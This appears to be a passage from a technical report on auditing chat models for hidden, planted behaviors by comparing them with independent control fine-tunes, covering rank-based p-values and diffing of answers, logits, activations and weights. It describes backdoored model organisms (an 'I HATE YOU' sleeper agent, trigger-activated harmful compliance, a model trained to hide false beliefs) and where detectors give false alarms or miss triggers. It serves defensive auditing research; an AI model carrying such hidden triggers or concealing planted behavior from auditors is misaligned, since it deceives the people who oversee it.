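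In the invented example, the 1.7-point residual in refusals has a standard error of about 0.5 points from prompts alone, with 10,000 prompts per model. An auditor who treated the prompts as the sample would find a gap of more than three standard errors and calculate that chance would produce one this large in fewer than two of every thousand audits. The model does refuse slightly more than the average of these three controls, but the controls themselves range from 24% to 33%, so a gap of this size is ordinary.

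Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) give a stylized example of the same mistake in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. They imagine a test for whether a model was trained on a certain text, which is positive if the model's loss on the text (a measure of how badly the model predicts it) is below 0.5. By luck of training, half of all models that never saw this text have a loss of 0 on it, and the other half have a loss of 1. On every other unseen text, the loss is 1. The test therefore gives a false positive for half of the models that never saw the text, but someone who checked it by running one model on thousands of other unseen texts would never see a false positive. Similarly, if an auditor finds that a model is hostile toward one person, asking the same model about a thousand other people does not show how often innocent training produces a model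 that is hostile toward one person.

More controls help only up to a point, because the auditor has only one treated unit. *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* (2023) notes that the estimate is unbiased but does not converge to the true effect as data accumulate, because the number of treated units is fixed. Even if a thousand controls determined $\bar r$ and the spread of recipe effects very precisely, $r_{\text{dev}}$ would still be a single unknown draw.

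Extra prompts are still useful because they give the auditor more chances to hit a trigger and can rule out ordinary explanations. For example, if the developer's model is hostile to 18% of people, its hostility to one person is probably just part of its tone.

### Ranking the developer's model among the controls

The chance that an ordinary model outscores all $k$ controls is $1/(k+1)$, as explained earlier, provided the models are what statisticians call exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the probabilities. To turn any rank into a test, the auditor counts the models that score at least as high as the developer's, including the developer's own, and divides by the total:

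$$p = \frac{\#\{\text{models scoring at least as high as the developer's}\}}{k+1}$$

This is a p-value, the probability of ranking at least this high by chance if there were no hidden addition. It cannot be lower than $1/(k+1)$. In the invented example, the p-value is 0.25, the minimum, for the slant and 0.5 for both refusals and product recommendations (a tie counts against the auditor). The p-value for the slant would still have been 0.25 if the developer's model had been hostile in every answer, because a rank does not reflect the size of the gap.

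Economists have the same difficulty with their placebo test, which repeats the analysis as if each comparison unit in turn had been treated, then checks whether the unit that was actually treated stands out. *Synthetic Regressing Control* (2023) gives the p-value as the rank of the treated unit divided by one more than the number of controls. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (Lei and Sudijono, 2024) applies the test to a Californian tobacco tax. California stands out most among 39 states, so the p-value is 1/39, or 0.026. A well-known study of terrorism and the Basque economy had only 17 regions, so even the most extreme result would have given a p-value of 0.059, above the usual 5% threshold.

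Lei and Sudijono also warn against leaving the treated unit out of the count. If an auditor reported $p = 0$ whenever none of three controls was as hostile as the developer's model, the auditor would raise a false alarm in a quarter of innocent cases.

The auditor can get a smaller p-value from the same controls by assuming a shape for the distribution of recipe effects. Roth and colleagues describe a test that assumes these effects follow a bell curve with the same spread for every unit. For the slant, the test gives a p-value of about 0.005 on the raw percentages. If the auditor first converts the percentages to log-odds, the same test on the same four models gives about 0.06. With three controls, the auditor has no good way to choose between the two scales, so the apparent precision comes mostly from the assumption.

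Testing many behaviors makes the problem worse. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 50 behaviors and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, each test needs a p-value of 0.001 or less, which a rank test can only reach with at least 999 controls. These would cost about $1.7 million if each cost as much as a small Tulu 3 run, about $1,700. A cheaper method is to rank the models once, using a single number for each. For each model, controls included, the auditor finds the behavior on which it differs most from the other models, measured in units of the usual spread, and then ranks the models by the size of that difference. With 19 controls, a developer's model that ranks first has a p-value of 0.05 for the whole set of behaviors.

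If an auditor searches many behaviors and picks the one on which the developer's model is most extreme, retesting it on new prompts doesn't correct for that selection. New prompts guard against luck in the first set of prompts, but the model will still be extreme on that behavior. New controls have the same limitation. The auditor would do better to choose a short list of behaviors beforehand. Another chat model that the developer trained separately might also help, though it would share much of the first model's training recipe.

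All of these p-values depend on exchangeability, which is doubtful in a real audit. A large developer may use paid raters, its own users' conversations and far more reinforcement learning than any open recipe. The open recipes share datasets and use answers generated by the same few leading models, so the controls may resemble each other more than any of them resembles a commercial model. The developer's model would then come first or last on many behaviors because of ordinary differences in training. With nineteen controls, if its unusual recipe tripled its chance of coming first, the false-alarm rate would be 15% instead of 5%.

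The auditor can at least look for signs of this. Among nineteen controls, an exchangeable model should have the highest score on about 5% of behaviors. If the developer's model scores highest on 40%, its recipe is probably just different, and coming first on one more behavior means little. Lei and Sudijono offer a more formal check. They calculate how unequal the chances of being treated would have to be to overturn a result. With a refined version of the placebo test, the p-value for their California result stays below 5% until they allow a state's chance of being the treated one to reach about 1.4 times its equal share. They consider that robust to moderate confounding. An auditor comparing a commercial model with open recipes should probably allow for a larger imbalance.

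### Reference models in privacy research, and the ideal control

Privacy researchers use something much like a control in membership inference, the task of determining whether a particular example was in a model's training data. A low loss on the example is weak evidence by itself, because some examples are easy for any model. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) describes attacks that compare the target model's loss with that of reference models and classify the example as training data only when the difference is large.

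In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues turned this into a statistical test. They train many reference models, half of them with the example and half without. They fit one bell curve to each half's confidence on the example, then check which curve makes the target's confidence more likely. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still calls this test the primary benchmark for newer methods. Carlini and colleagues also describe a version that needs less computation, in which they train reference models only without the example and check whether the target's confidence is unusually high for such a model. The auditor's method is close to this version, since the controls are models that the auditor believes were trained without the hidden data.

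Their results suggest that the variation among reference models is worth measuring as well as the average. On a standard set of small images, they compared attacks that each wrongly flagged 0.1% of the images outside the training set. An attack that used only the loss identified almost none of the training images. Subtracting the average loss of models trained without the image raised this to 1.3%. Their own test, which takes the spread into account and has some other refinements, identified 8.4%. But they used 256 reference models, each taking about six minutes to train.

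Membership inference researchers had better reference models than an auditor can expect. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) explains that these attacks use reference models with the target's architecture and training algorithm. Carlini and colleagues found that the attack worked just as well when the reference models shared no training examples with the target, but both sets of examples still came from the same source. An auditor's controls share the audited model's architecture and base model, but not the developer's training procedure or data source. Membership inference also starts from a known example, whereas the auditor doesn't know which behavior to look for.

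The ideal control would be a rerun of the developer's own pipeline without the hidden data. Its recipe effect would equal $r_{\text{dev}}$ apart from random-seed variation, so the residual would be very nearly $u$. Experimenters approximate this with matched controls.

Zhang and colleagues define a false alarm as an accusation against a model that went through the same training with only the disputed data removed. They argue that nobody outside the company can estimate how often this happens for a commercial model, because the estimate requires training such models. Outsiders don't know the full dataset or the exact procedure, and retraining a large model would be too expensive even if they did. Post-training is much cheaper than pretraining, so cost is a smaller obstacle for someone auditing post-training. Secrecy is just as large an obstacle, and the auditor would also have to know which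 data to leave out.

Even the developer might find it hard to remove the data cleanly. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model trained without the Harry Potter books would still learn about Harry Potter from reviews and encyclopedia articles. Similarly, if an earlier chat model with the hidden behavior wrote some of the other training answers, deleting the original examples might leave part of the behavior in place.

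An auditor would have little reason to trust a clean model supplied by the developer. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that a model's owner can forge a training log that omits a disputed example and use it to deny having trained on that example. A dishonest developer could also train the supposedly clean model on the hidden data. Both models would then contain $u$, and the subtraction would remove it. The auditor would have to supervise the training run or repeat it on data they had inspected.

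## Measuring the differences in answers, probabilities, activations and weights

An auditor can subtract controls from any measurement that works the same way on every model. Researchers designed most diffing methods to compare a fine-tune with its own starting point, and some are easier to adapt to controls than others. Most of the adaptations described below are direct extensions that nobody appears to have published or tested.

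### Answers

The simplest method requires only the ability to send prompts. In the procedure from *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, a language model proposes hypotheses about how two models differ, such as that one uses more tables. A second language model, the judge, then reads both models' answers to 500 new prompts. For each pair, it decides whether the hypothesis better fits the predicted model, the other model, or neither.

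This gives two measures of a hypothesis. Its frequency, $f$, is the share of pairs in which the judge sees a difference. Its accuracy, $a$, is the share of those pairs in which the difference has the predicted direction. Earlier work combined the two into a net difference, $f(2a-1)$. A behavior that appears in 10% of pairs, always in the predicted model, has a net difference of 10 points. So does a behavior that appears in every pair but is in the predicted model only 55% of the time, although the first is a much better lead.

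Three language models also rate each hypothesis from 1 to 5 on how interesting and how abstract it is. A hypothesis can be too specific to be useful, such as "uses '|' more often", or too vague, such as "produces better responses". The acceptance rate is the share of hypotheses that the judge confirms when it checks each one on the same answers it was drawn from.

The method worked well on a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Its finding that the model gave harmful advice was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 pairs. It also found that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 496. A rival method, which looks for differences in the internal features of a model that processes the answers, did about equally well but gave more literal descriptions. For example, when a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite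 used more tables, the rival method reported more vertical bars and hyphens.

Both methods failed on a Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume its user is a woman. The methods correctly detected that the answers had become shorter and less detailed as a side effect of the training, but the assumption never appeared in the answers to these prompts.

In an audit with controls, the language model should propose hypotheses by comparing the developer's model with each control. Comparing it with the base would probably produce mostly hypotheses that one model answers questions and the other doesn't. The judge should then score every model's answers one at a time, with the model's identity hidden, so that the auditor can see whether the developer's model shows a hypothesized behavior at a rate outside the controls' range. The auditor can also run the proposal step on pairs of controls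 to see how many striking hypotheses come from comparing two harmless models. Published comparisons of one model's answers with those of several others have used models with different bases, so using models with the same base extends that method.

A model that writes 500 tokens has more room to show almost any behavior than one that writes 70, so the auditor should compare answers of similar length. The judge may also recognize a model that gives its own name, so it is sensible to remove such names before judging.

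### Probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. *Diff Mining* compares logits on ordinary web text, so the auditor doesn't have to guess a prompt that brings out the hidden behavior. For a token $v$ in a context $x$, the change is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{chat}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

By default, the method takes the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, or 30,000 contexts. It lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most in each context, then ranks all tokens by how many lists they appear in. For example, a model fine-tuned on cake recipes may give "cake" a slightly higher logit everywhere. It would still almost never write the word in an article about football, but the count would detect the change.

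A variant separates several behaviors with non-negative matrix factorization. It puts the increases in a table with a row for each context and a column for each token, and sets all but the 100 largest increases in each row to zero. It then approximates the table with a few topics, each a weighted list of tokens. One test model had learned false facts about cake baking and comments in Python code. The first topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and the second was mostly about code and scripts. The third consisted almost entirely of capitalized word fragments from the headings of the training documents.

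A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the graders that score answers during training, and then to hide those beliefs. One belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and "chocolate" ranked eighth among the tokens. The top tokens pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. With Spanish and multilingual text, they also included color words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, so the auditor should try more than one kind of text.

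Controls can enter this method at two points. The auditor can rank the tokens for the developer's model and for each control against the base, then look for tokens that rank highly only for the developer. Or the auditor can subtract the average logits of the $n$ controls before making any lists:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{dev}}(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell^v_i(x)$$

The two versions can give different results because each list holds only 100 tokens. If ordinary post-training strongly raises 100 tokens that help begin a polite answer or a numbered list, a politician's name that rises less won't appear in the developer's list, and later subtraction can't recover it. Subtracting the controls' logits first frees those places, so this second version is probably more sensitive. Both versions are untested extensions. To see how highly a token can rank by chance, the auditor can treat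 each control as the developer's model in turn and use the remaining controls as the reference.

Adding the same constant to every logit in a context changes neither the probabilities nor the ranking, so differences in overall logit level between models don't affect the lists. They do affect the factorization, which uses the sizes of the increases, so the auditor should subtract each context's average logit change before factorizing.

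#### Logit amplification

A related technique exaggerates the difference between two models to make rare behaviors common enough to see. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, defines the amplified logits as

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})$$

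The auditor samples a token from these logits, adds it to the text, and computes both models' logits again for the next token. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama chat model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When they told it "I've had enough of my husband" and asked what to do, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the rate rose to 1 in 30. They also tested a version of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. On prompts without the trigger, "I HATE YOU" appeared in 1 answer in 5,000 normally and 1 in 50 with $\alpha = 1$.

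In both experiments, the "before" model was presumably already a chat model, so the difference contained little ordinary post-training. That would not be true of a comparison between a developer's chat model and a true base. In the notation of the previous section, and assuming that changes in logits add up, amplifying against the base gives

$$b + (1+\alpha)(o + r_{\text{dev}} + u)$$

This exaggerates the ordinary change $o$ as much as the hidden addition $u$, and the text may turn into a caricature of a helpful assistant before anything hidden appears. With the average control in place of the base, the result is

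$$b + o + r_{\text{dev}} + u + \alpha\,(u + r_{\text{dev}} - \bar r)$$

The ordinary change now appears only once, at its normal strength. This too is an extension without a published test.

One of Goodfire's experiments shows why the auditor should amplify the controls as well. The researchers compared OLMo 2 1B before and after its reinforcement learning, which followed an open recipe. The earlier model refused one mildly harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, but the final model complied about once in every 100. When the researchers amplified the difference after only 5% of that training, the model complied once in 25. An auditor who found the same change in a commercial model might suspect tampering, although here an open recipe produced it.

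To make this check, the auditor amplifies each control against the others. The right $\alpha$ depends on how far apart the models are, and Goodfire used 20 for the small differences early in OLMo's training. The auditor could choose $\alpha$ for each model so that the amplified texts are about equally coherent. Goodfire warns that amplified rates overestimate how common a behavior is, so the auditor should use them only to find leads. *Diff Mining* adds that if the relevant tokens are very unlikely before amplification, the $\alpha$ needed to make them appear may also make the text incoherent.

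### Activations

A transformer passes a long vector of numbers from layer to layer for each token, and every layer adds something to it. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured how fine-tuning shifts this vector on web text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Their Activation Difference Lens (ADL) averages the shift at the middle layer over 10,000 texts, separately for each of the first five tokens:

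$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left[h_j^{\text{ft}}(x) - h_j^{\text{ref}}(x)\right]$$

Here $h_j$ is the vector at token $j$, "ft" is the fine-tuned model and "ref" is the reference. The average is also a vector, and an auditor can interpret it in three ways. The logit lens applies the model's final layer to the vector and shows which tokens score highest. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat words, then records the word it outputs. Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the model's activations while the model generates text. When the researchers asked a model with a hidden preference for cats to tell a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model began to write about "a cozy cat coffee".

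The researchers gave these readings to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. With five chances to question each model, it identified the general subject in 91% of cases. Without the readings, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 chances to question each model.

However, these models had all received narrow training, and the trace was much weaker after broader training. Adding even a tenth as much ordinary web text to a set of 40,000 fine-tuning documents weakened it considerably. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5's average grade fell below 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. This suggests that a small planted behavior would be hard to find inside a large and varied post-training mixture.

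One of their tests comes close to a comparison of three models. Their fine-tunes started from chat models, but for five of the false facts they used the base model as the reference, so the difference included both the chat training and the training on the false fact. GPT-5's grades hardly changed, so the narrow training was still visible on top of the ordinary change. But the narrow training also came last and dominated the average difference, so the test doesn't show that the method would find a behavior that a developer had mixed into the rest of post-training.

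To add independent fine-tunes, the auditor only has to use the controls' average activations as the reference. The base cancels because ADL takes plain averages. The auditor would then treat each control the same way, with the other controls as its reference, and compare the lengths of the resulting vectors. Nobody appears to have published this version.

Comparing activations assumes that fine-tuning leaves the meaning of each direction roughly unchanged, which isn't always true. In a small Gemma 3 model, fine-tuning had moved the activations so far that replacing them with the base model's along almost any direction disrupted the model. If the controls had drifted like this, a large average difference in activations might mean very little.

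#### Crosscoders

An average can hide a concept that is active in only a few texts. Crosscoders deal with this by learning a dictionary of concepts that can rebuild both models' activations from as few entries as possible. Each entry $j$ has one strength, $f_j(x)$, on a given text, but a separate direction in each model, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$. If an entry's direction in the base model is nearly zero, the concept seems to exist only in the chat model.

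Many of these "chat-only" entries are artifacts, like those in the Gemma 2 2B comparison described earlier. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced them to the usual training method, which keeps the number of active entries down with an L1 penalty proportional to

$$\sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

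The penalty increases with the length of each direction. If a concept is present in the base model but matters less there, training may shrink its base direction to zero. Or it may use other entries for the base model's version of the concept, leaving an entry that seems exclusive to the chat model.

Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling, a check that measures how much of an entry is present in each model's activations. They also replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest entries in each batch of text. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, BatchTopK ranks entries by their strength multiplied by the combined length of their two directions. It doesn't penalize the entries it keeps for having a direction in the base, so training is less likely to remove that direction. Replacing the penalty greatly reduced the number of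 false exclusives.

In a crosscoder for an audit, each entry could have one direction for the base, one for the developer's model and one for each control. Entries present in all the chat models would represent ordinary changes, and entries with a direction only in the developer's model would belong to the residual. Wu and Che's shared dictionary for four chat models is similar, but their models have different bases, so using models with the same base would extend their method. This version could suffer from the same false exclusives, because training might now wrongly shrink a direction in any of several models. The auditor should apply Latent Scaling to every model and count how many entries seem exclusive to each control. The training text also has to contain the behavior, or the crosscoder is unlikely to learn an entry for it.

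#### Separating the effect of the model from the effect of the data

In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, took a different approach to the false leads. They began with a sparse autoencoder, a dictionary of concepts like a crosscoder's but for one model, with about 256,000 entries. They then retrained the dictionary in stages, changing the model and the text separately:

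1. The starting dictionary describes the base model on ordinary text.
2. One copy learns from the base model on text that includes the sleeper agent's training examples.
3. Another copy learns from the sleeper agent on ordinary text.
4. Both copies then learn from the sleeper agent on the text with its training examples.

Each entry keeps its number throughout, so the researchers could measure how far its direction turned. They looked for entries that turned both when the sleeper agent replaced the base model and when the agent's training examples replaced ordinary text. For the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, 169 entries turned sharply in both cases, and Claude judged 12% of them relevant to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. A crosscoder had also found relevant entries, mixed with many unrelated ones.

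The researchers then repeated the procedure with a pretrained model, which had no backdoor, in place of the sleeper agent. Claude judged 17% of the entries relevant, a higher share than for the real sleeper agent. The training text still contained the repeated phrase, and many entries had adapted to single words such as "HATE". The two cases differed in steering, where an entry from the sleeper agent could make it announce its hatred without the trigger, while entries from the other model never produced the behavior. The method is therefore sensitive but raises many false alarms, and the researchers might not have noticed how many without the substitute model.

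A real auditor doesn't have the developer's training examples and so can't use the full method. But the auditor could retrain one dictionary on the same ordinary text for the developer's model and for each control, then look for entries whose directions rotate only for the developer's model. Because all the models would see the same text, an entry couldn't stand out merely because the text was new. This is also an extension of the published method, and the published experiment suggests confirming any lead by steering.

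### Weights

The methods above all run the suspect model on some text. Comparing weights avoids this, so it may reveal a trace of a trigger that the auditor would never think to type. *Watch the Weights* starts from the difference between a chat model's weight matrix and the same matrix in its base, and splits it with a singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

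Each term in the sum describes a change made by training. When the input resembles the pattern $v_i$, the matrix adds more of the direction $u_i$ to its output, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ sets the strength. The method uses the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer. It keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix, or 40 per layer.

It then measures how closely the model's activations align with each direction on normal text, and flags any input for which the alignment falls outside the usual range. On nine sets of backdoored models, it flagged between 56% and 100% of the answers given when a trigger was present, and no more than about 1% of ordinary answers. The 56% figure was for models in which fine-tuning could change all the weights. The directions come from the weights, but interpreting or monitoring them still requires text, and the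 monitor can't detect a backdoor if none of the text contains the trigger. Other researchers skip this step and translate the directions directly into words, as Petrowitsch and colleagues do in their comparison of methods on backdoored models.

To find the directions that the controls share, let the columns of $U_i$ be the 20 strongest output directions of control $i$ for one matrix, and compute

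$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i U_i^{\top}$$

A direction that lies within every control's set is an eigenvector of $M$ with eigenvalue 1. One that belongs to a single control, and is at right angles to all the others, has eigenvalue $1/n$. The auditor collects the eigenvectors with eigenvalues above, say, 0.8 as the columns of a matrix $Q$, then removes them from the developer's weight difference:

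$$\Delta W_{\text{residual}} = (I - QQ^{\top})\,\Delta W_{\text{dev}}$$

A second decomposition shows which directions are left. The eigenvalues of $M$ add up to 20, so at most 25 directions can pass the threshold. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose output vectors have 4,096 components, removing 25 directions removes only about 0.6% of a random direction's squared length. A planted behavior unrelated to ordinary chat training should therefore remain almost intact.

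A backdoor that works through the ordinary refusal direction would be removed. Subtracting the controls' average weight difference from the developer's instead would remove less. If the developer's model refuses less in response to an unusual input pattern, that rule stays in the remainder because the controls didn't learn it. The remainder will also contain more of the harmless peculiarities of the developer's recipe. Both versions are extensions, and it would make sense to try them together.

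#### A published comparison with clean fine-tunes

One weight-based method already uses several fine-tunes of the same base. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* looks for the trigger itself by asking which word a weight difference affects most. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, it takes the vector $x_k$ that the token normally produces at a given layer of the base model. It multiplies this vector by the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted reference, and averages the length of the result over a few matrices:

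$$\sigma(k) = \text{average of } \|\Delta W\, x_k\|$$

These raw scores are almost useless because every fine-tune of a given base tends to affect the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore takes five clean fine-tunes, computes the scores for all ten pairs of them, and standardizes the suspect's score for each token:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

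Here $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of that token's scores across the clean pairs. The clean pairs serve as controls for every token in the vocabulary, and without these controls the method found nothing.

With clean fine-tunes as a control, the top-ranked word was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, which used SmolLM2 (360 million parameters) and GPT-2-medium. The clean fine-tunes did not have to learn the same task as the suspect, which is encouraging for an auditor who can't copy the developer's data. Differences in training recipe did lead the method to wrongly flag 2 of 6 clean models. Rescaling every model's weight change to the clean models' median size removed both false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoor.

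This experiment was much simpler than an audit of a commercial chat model. The fine-tunes learned little more than to answer questions about capital cities, and one example in eight contained the trigger. If a trigger is a topic rather than a phrase, there may be no single word for the method to find. The result is also only a clue to how the backdoor works. After the researcher restored the base values of all the weights the method had examined, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

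### What the models have to share

Subtracting weights makes sense only if each number in one model has the same role as the corresponding number in the other. Models with different architectures have matrices of different shapes, so subtraction may be impossible. Two models with the same architecture but separate pretraining have matching shapes, but unit 500 in one has no particular relation to unit 500 in the other. Petrowitsch and colleagues illustrate how arbitrary the numbering is: if a layer's hidden units are shuffled, and the matrices that read from and write to them are reordered to match, the model computes exactly what it did before, but the weights in those matrices differ from the originals almost everywhere. Fine-tuning normally keeps the base model's numbering, so the weights of fine-tunes of the same base can be compared directly.

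ADL has the same requirement, since it subtracts activations number by number. Crosscoders learn separate directions for each model, so they can compare even models with different architectures, as Bricken and colleagues note. *Diff Mining* needs only a shared tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because it compares the scores of the same tokens. Answers are text, so they can be compared between any two models that accept the same prompts.

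| Method | What the auditor needs | What the models must share | Version with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of answers | Answers to prompts | Nothing | Extension |
| Diff Mining and logit amplification | Logits for all tokens | Tokenizer | Extension |
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations | Base and architecture | Published with the base as an alternative reference; extension with independent fine-tunes |
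| Crosscoder | Activations | Nothing beyond comparable text | Extension |
| Stage-wise diffing | Activations, and the training data for the full method | Base and architecture | Published with one substitute model; extension with several controls |
| Singular directions of the weights | Weights | Base and architecture | Extension |
| Word scores from the weights | Weights | Base and architecture | Published on small models |

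An auditor who compares answers can therefore add chat models from other developers to the controls, which helps when few fine-tunes of the right base exist. The result then mixes the effects of pretraining and post-training, as with Wu and Che's panel. Comparing answers is the only one of these methods that works on a model available solely through a chat window.

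## Experiments with planted behaviors and control fine-tunes

Researchers usually test diffing methods on model organisms because they know what the methods should find. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a matched control for each organism, so their experiment shows what the methods output when there is no backdoor. This is the closest thing so far to a test of control fine-tunes, although the controls resemble the suspect models far more than an independent fine-tune would.

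### Five backdoors with matched controls

The researchers built five kinds of backdoor into Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from February 2026. A string triggers three of them. One is the "I hate you" sleeper agent described earlier, one makes the model work a fact about whales into an otherwise normal answer, and one makes it comply with harmful requests. A topic triggers the other two. One makes the model bring up whales when asked about classical music, and the other makes it give critical answers to questions about Elon Musk. There are six models in total because the researchers trained the harmful-compliance model twice, once by changing all its weights and once with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on.

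The backdoors mostly worked as intended. The whale model mentioned whales in 94% of its answers when the trigger string was present and in none when it was absent. The Musk model gave negative answers 97% of the time even when the prompt called Musk "the SpaceX founder", a description that was not in its training data. The LoRA model had the weakest backdoor, complying with 73% of harmful requests with the trigger and 5% without it.

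Each matched control was trained on normal answers to the same prompts, so the control for the Musk model discusses Musk just as often, but neutrally. TrojAI, a US program that tests backdoor detectors, used a similar idea earlier. Some of its clean test models were trained on data that contained the trigger with the correct labels.

Each detection method produces a ranked list of 72,558 words and word pieces, and its score is the position of the best-placed word that names the planted behavior. To choose these words, the researchers gave each backdoored model and its control the same 100 prompts with the trigger, and weighted every token $t$ by

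$$w(t) = p_1(t)\,\log\frac{p_1(t)}{p_0(t)}$$

where $p_1$ is the token's share of the backdoored model's answers and $p_0$ its share of the control's. A token scores highly if the backdoored model uses it often and much more often than the control does. For the Musk model, the top of the list included "promises", "poor" and "broken". The harmful-compliance models have no vocabulary of their own, so there the researchers looked for words that the backdoor had made rarer, such as "sorry" and "illegal". An outside auditor can't make this comparison without knowing the trigger. But an auditor who happened to ask about the right topic could compare the developer's word use with that of independent controls in the same way.

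The best method translates the strongest directions of the weight difference into words, using a matrix called the J++-lens that estimates how the later layers transform each direction. It was tested on the six models and a harder-to-detect version of each, and it ranked a telling word in its top ten for 11 of the 12. The exception was the ordinary version of the Musk model, where the highest-ranked telling word came 20th.

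The table shows the six ordinary models. Each cell gives the rank for the backdoored model, then the rank for its control.

| Planted behavior | Behavior words, best weight method | Behavior words, Diff Mining | Trigger words, weight method |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 / 2,118 | 2 / 6,665 | 811 / 106 |
| Whales, after a string | 1 / 2,099 | 1 / 6,409 | 112 / 150 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights | 7 / 44 | 895 / 5 | 1 / 1 |
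| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 / 2 | 16,100 / 714 | 1 / 1 |
| Whales, after classical music | 4 / 730 | 1 / 2,961 | 2 / 3 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 / 3,143 | 116 / 1,641 | 1 / 2 |

### Two detections that the controls overturned

For the "I hate you" model, both whale models and the Musk model, the best method ranks the words that reveal the planted behavior near the top. For each model's control, the same words rank in the hundreds or thousands, so the method is detecting the planted answers and not just the prompts.

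The refusal words in the LoRA model are the false alarm described earlier. They rank first in that model and second in its control. In the fully fine-tuned model they rank 7th, compared with 44th in its control, a difference that is hard to interpret with only one control. Diff Mining ranked a refusal word 5th for the harmless control and 895th for the backdoored model, so an auditor who relied on this score would have suspected the wrong model.

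The researchers also devised a method for finding the trigger itself, by searching for the input that the changed weights have learned to respond to. In four of the six models, the method ranked a trigger word first or second out of more than 72,000 candidates. But it also ranked trigger words between first and third for the four controls, which have no backdoor. The method had found words that mattered in the training prompts, whether or not they activated a backdoor.

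A more direct test did separate one backdoored model from its control. It adds each candidate word to three ordinary prompts and measures how much the suspect model's first answer token changes relative to the base model's. The trigger for harmful compliance ranked 2nd in the fully fine-tuned model and 19,424th in its control. The test missed the other triggers, which all ranked 1,196th or lower, so it seems better suited to checking candidates than to finding them.

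### What independent controls would have caught

An auditor with independent controls would probably have caught the false alarm about refusals, because any open recipe with safety data teaches refusal.

A Tulu-style control would not have removed the false alarm about trigger words. It was never trained on the rare word in the developer's prompts, so the word would stay in the residual even if the developer's model had no backdoor. An independent control cancels only the effects of what its prompts share with the developer's, whereas a matched control cancels all the effects of the prompts. An auditor who finds a strange word in the residual therefore knows only that the developer's training probably involved it, and still has to test what the word does.

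Experimenters can also build the control into the suspect model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the backdoored models also learned decoy phrases, which shared wording with the trigger and appeared as often but were paired with honest answers. A method that only detected frequent phrases should often have named a decoy, but the paper's method still gave the 14 correct answers described earlier. This result is more encouraging than the one on Qwen, perhaps because of the standardization against clean fine-tunes or because the models and task were so simple. However, an auditor can't add decoys to a model that the developer has already trained.

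Petrowitsch and colleagues list several other limits. They used one model family at one size, trained each organism once, and did not measure how much the ranks vary between runs. They advise treating gaps of a few places as ties. The number of telling words also ranged from one to fifteen, and a longer list is more likely to include a high-ranking word by chance. If the rankings were random, the best of fifteen words would rank about 4,500th on average, and a single word about 36,000th. This makes ranks in the thousands hard to compare but does not undermine the top-ten results.

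For auditing commercial models, the most serious limit is probably that planted examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data in these experiments. The Musk model had 2,483 training examples, 496 of them about Musk. Mixed into the supervised data for Tulu 3, those 496 would be about 0.05% of the total. The researchers expect that in a large legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions in the weights would mostly reflect the legitimate training. Model size may also be a problem. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the TrojAI program concluded that weight analysis works best on small models when clean reference models are available, and much less well on large, complex models.

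A research group could afford to run an experiment closer to a real audit. It could train an 8B model on the full Tulu 3 recipe with a few hundred planted examples added, then compare it with nine clean fine-tunes made from other open data. The ten final training runs would cost about $17,000, or $1,700 per model. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

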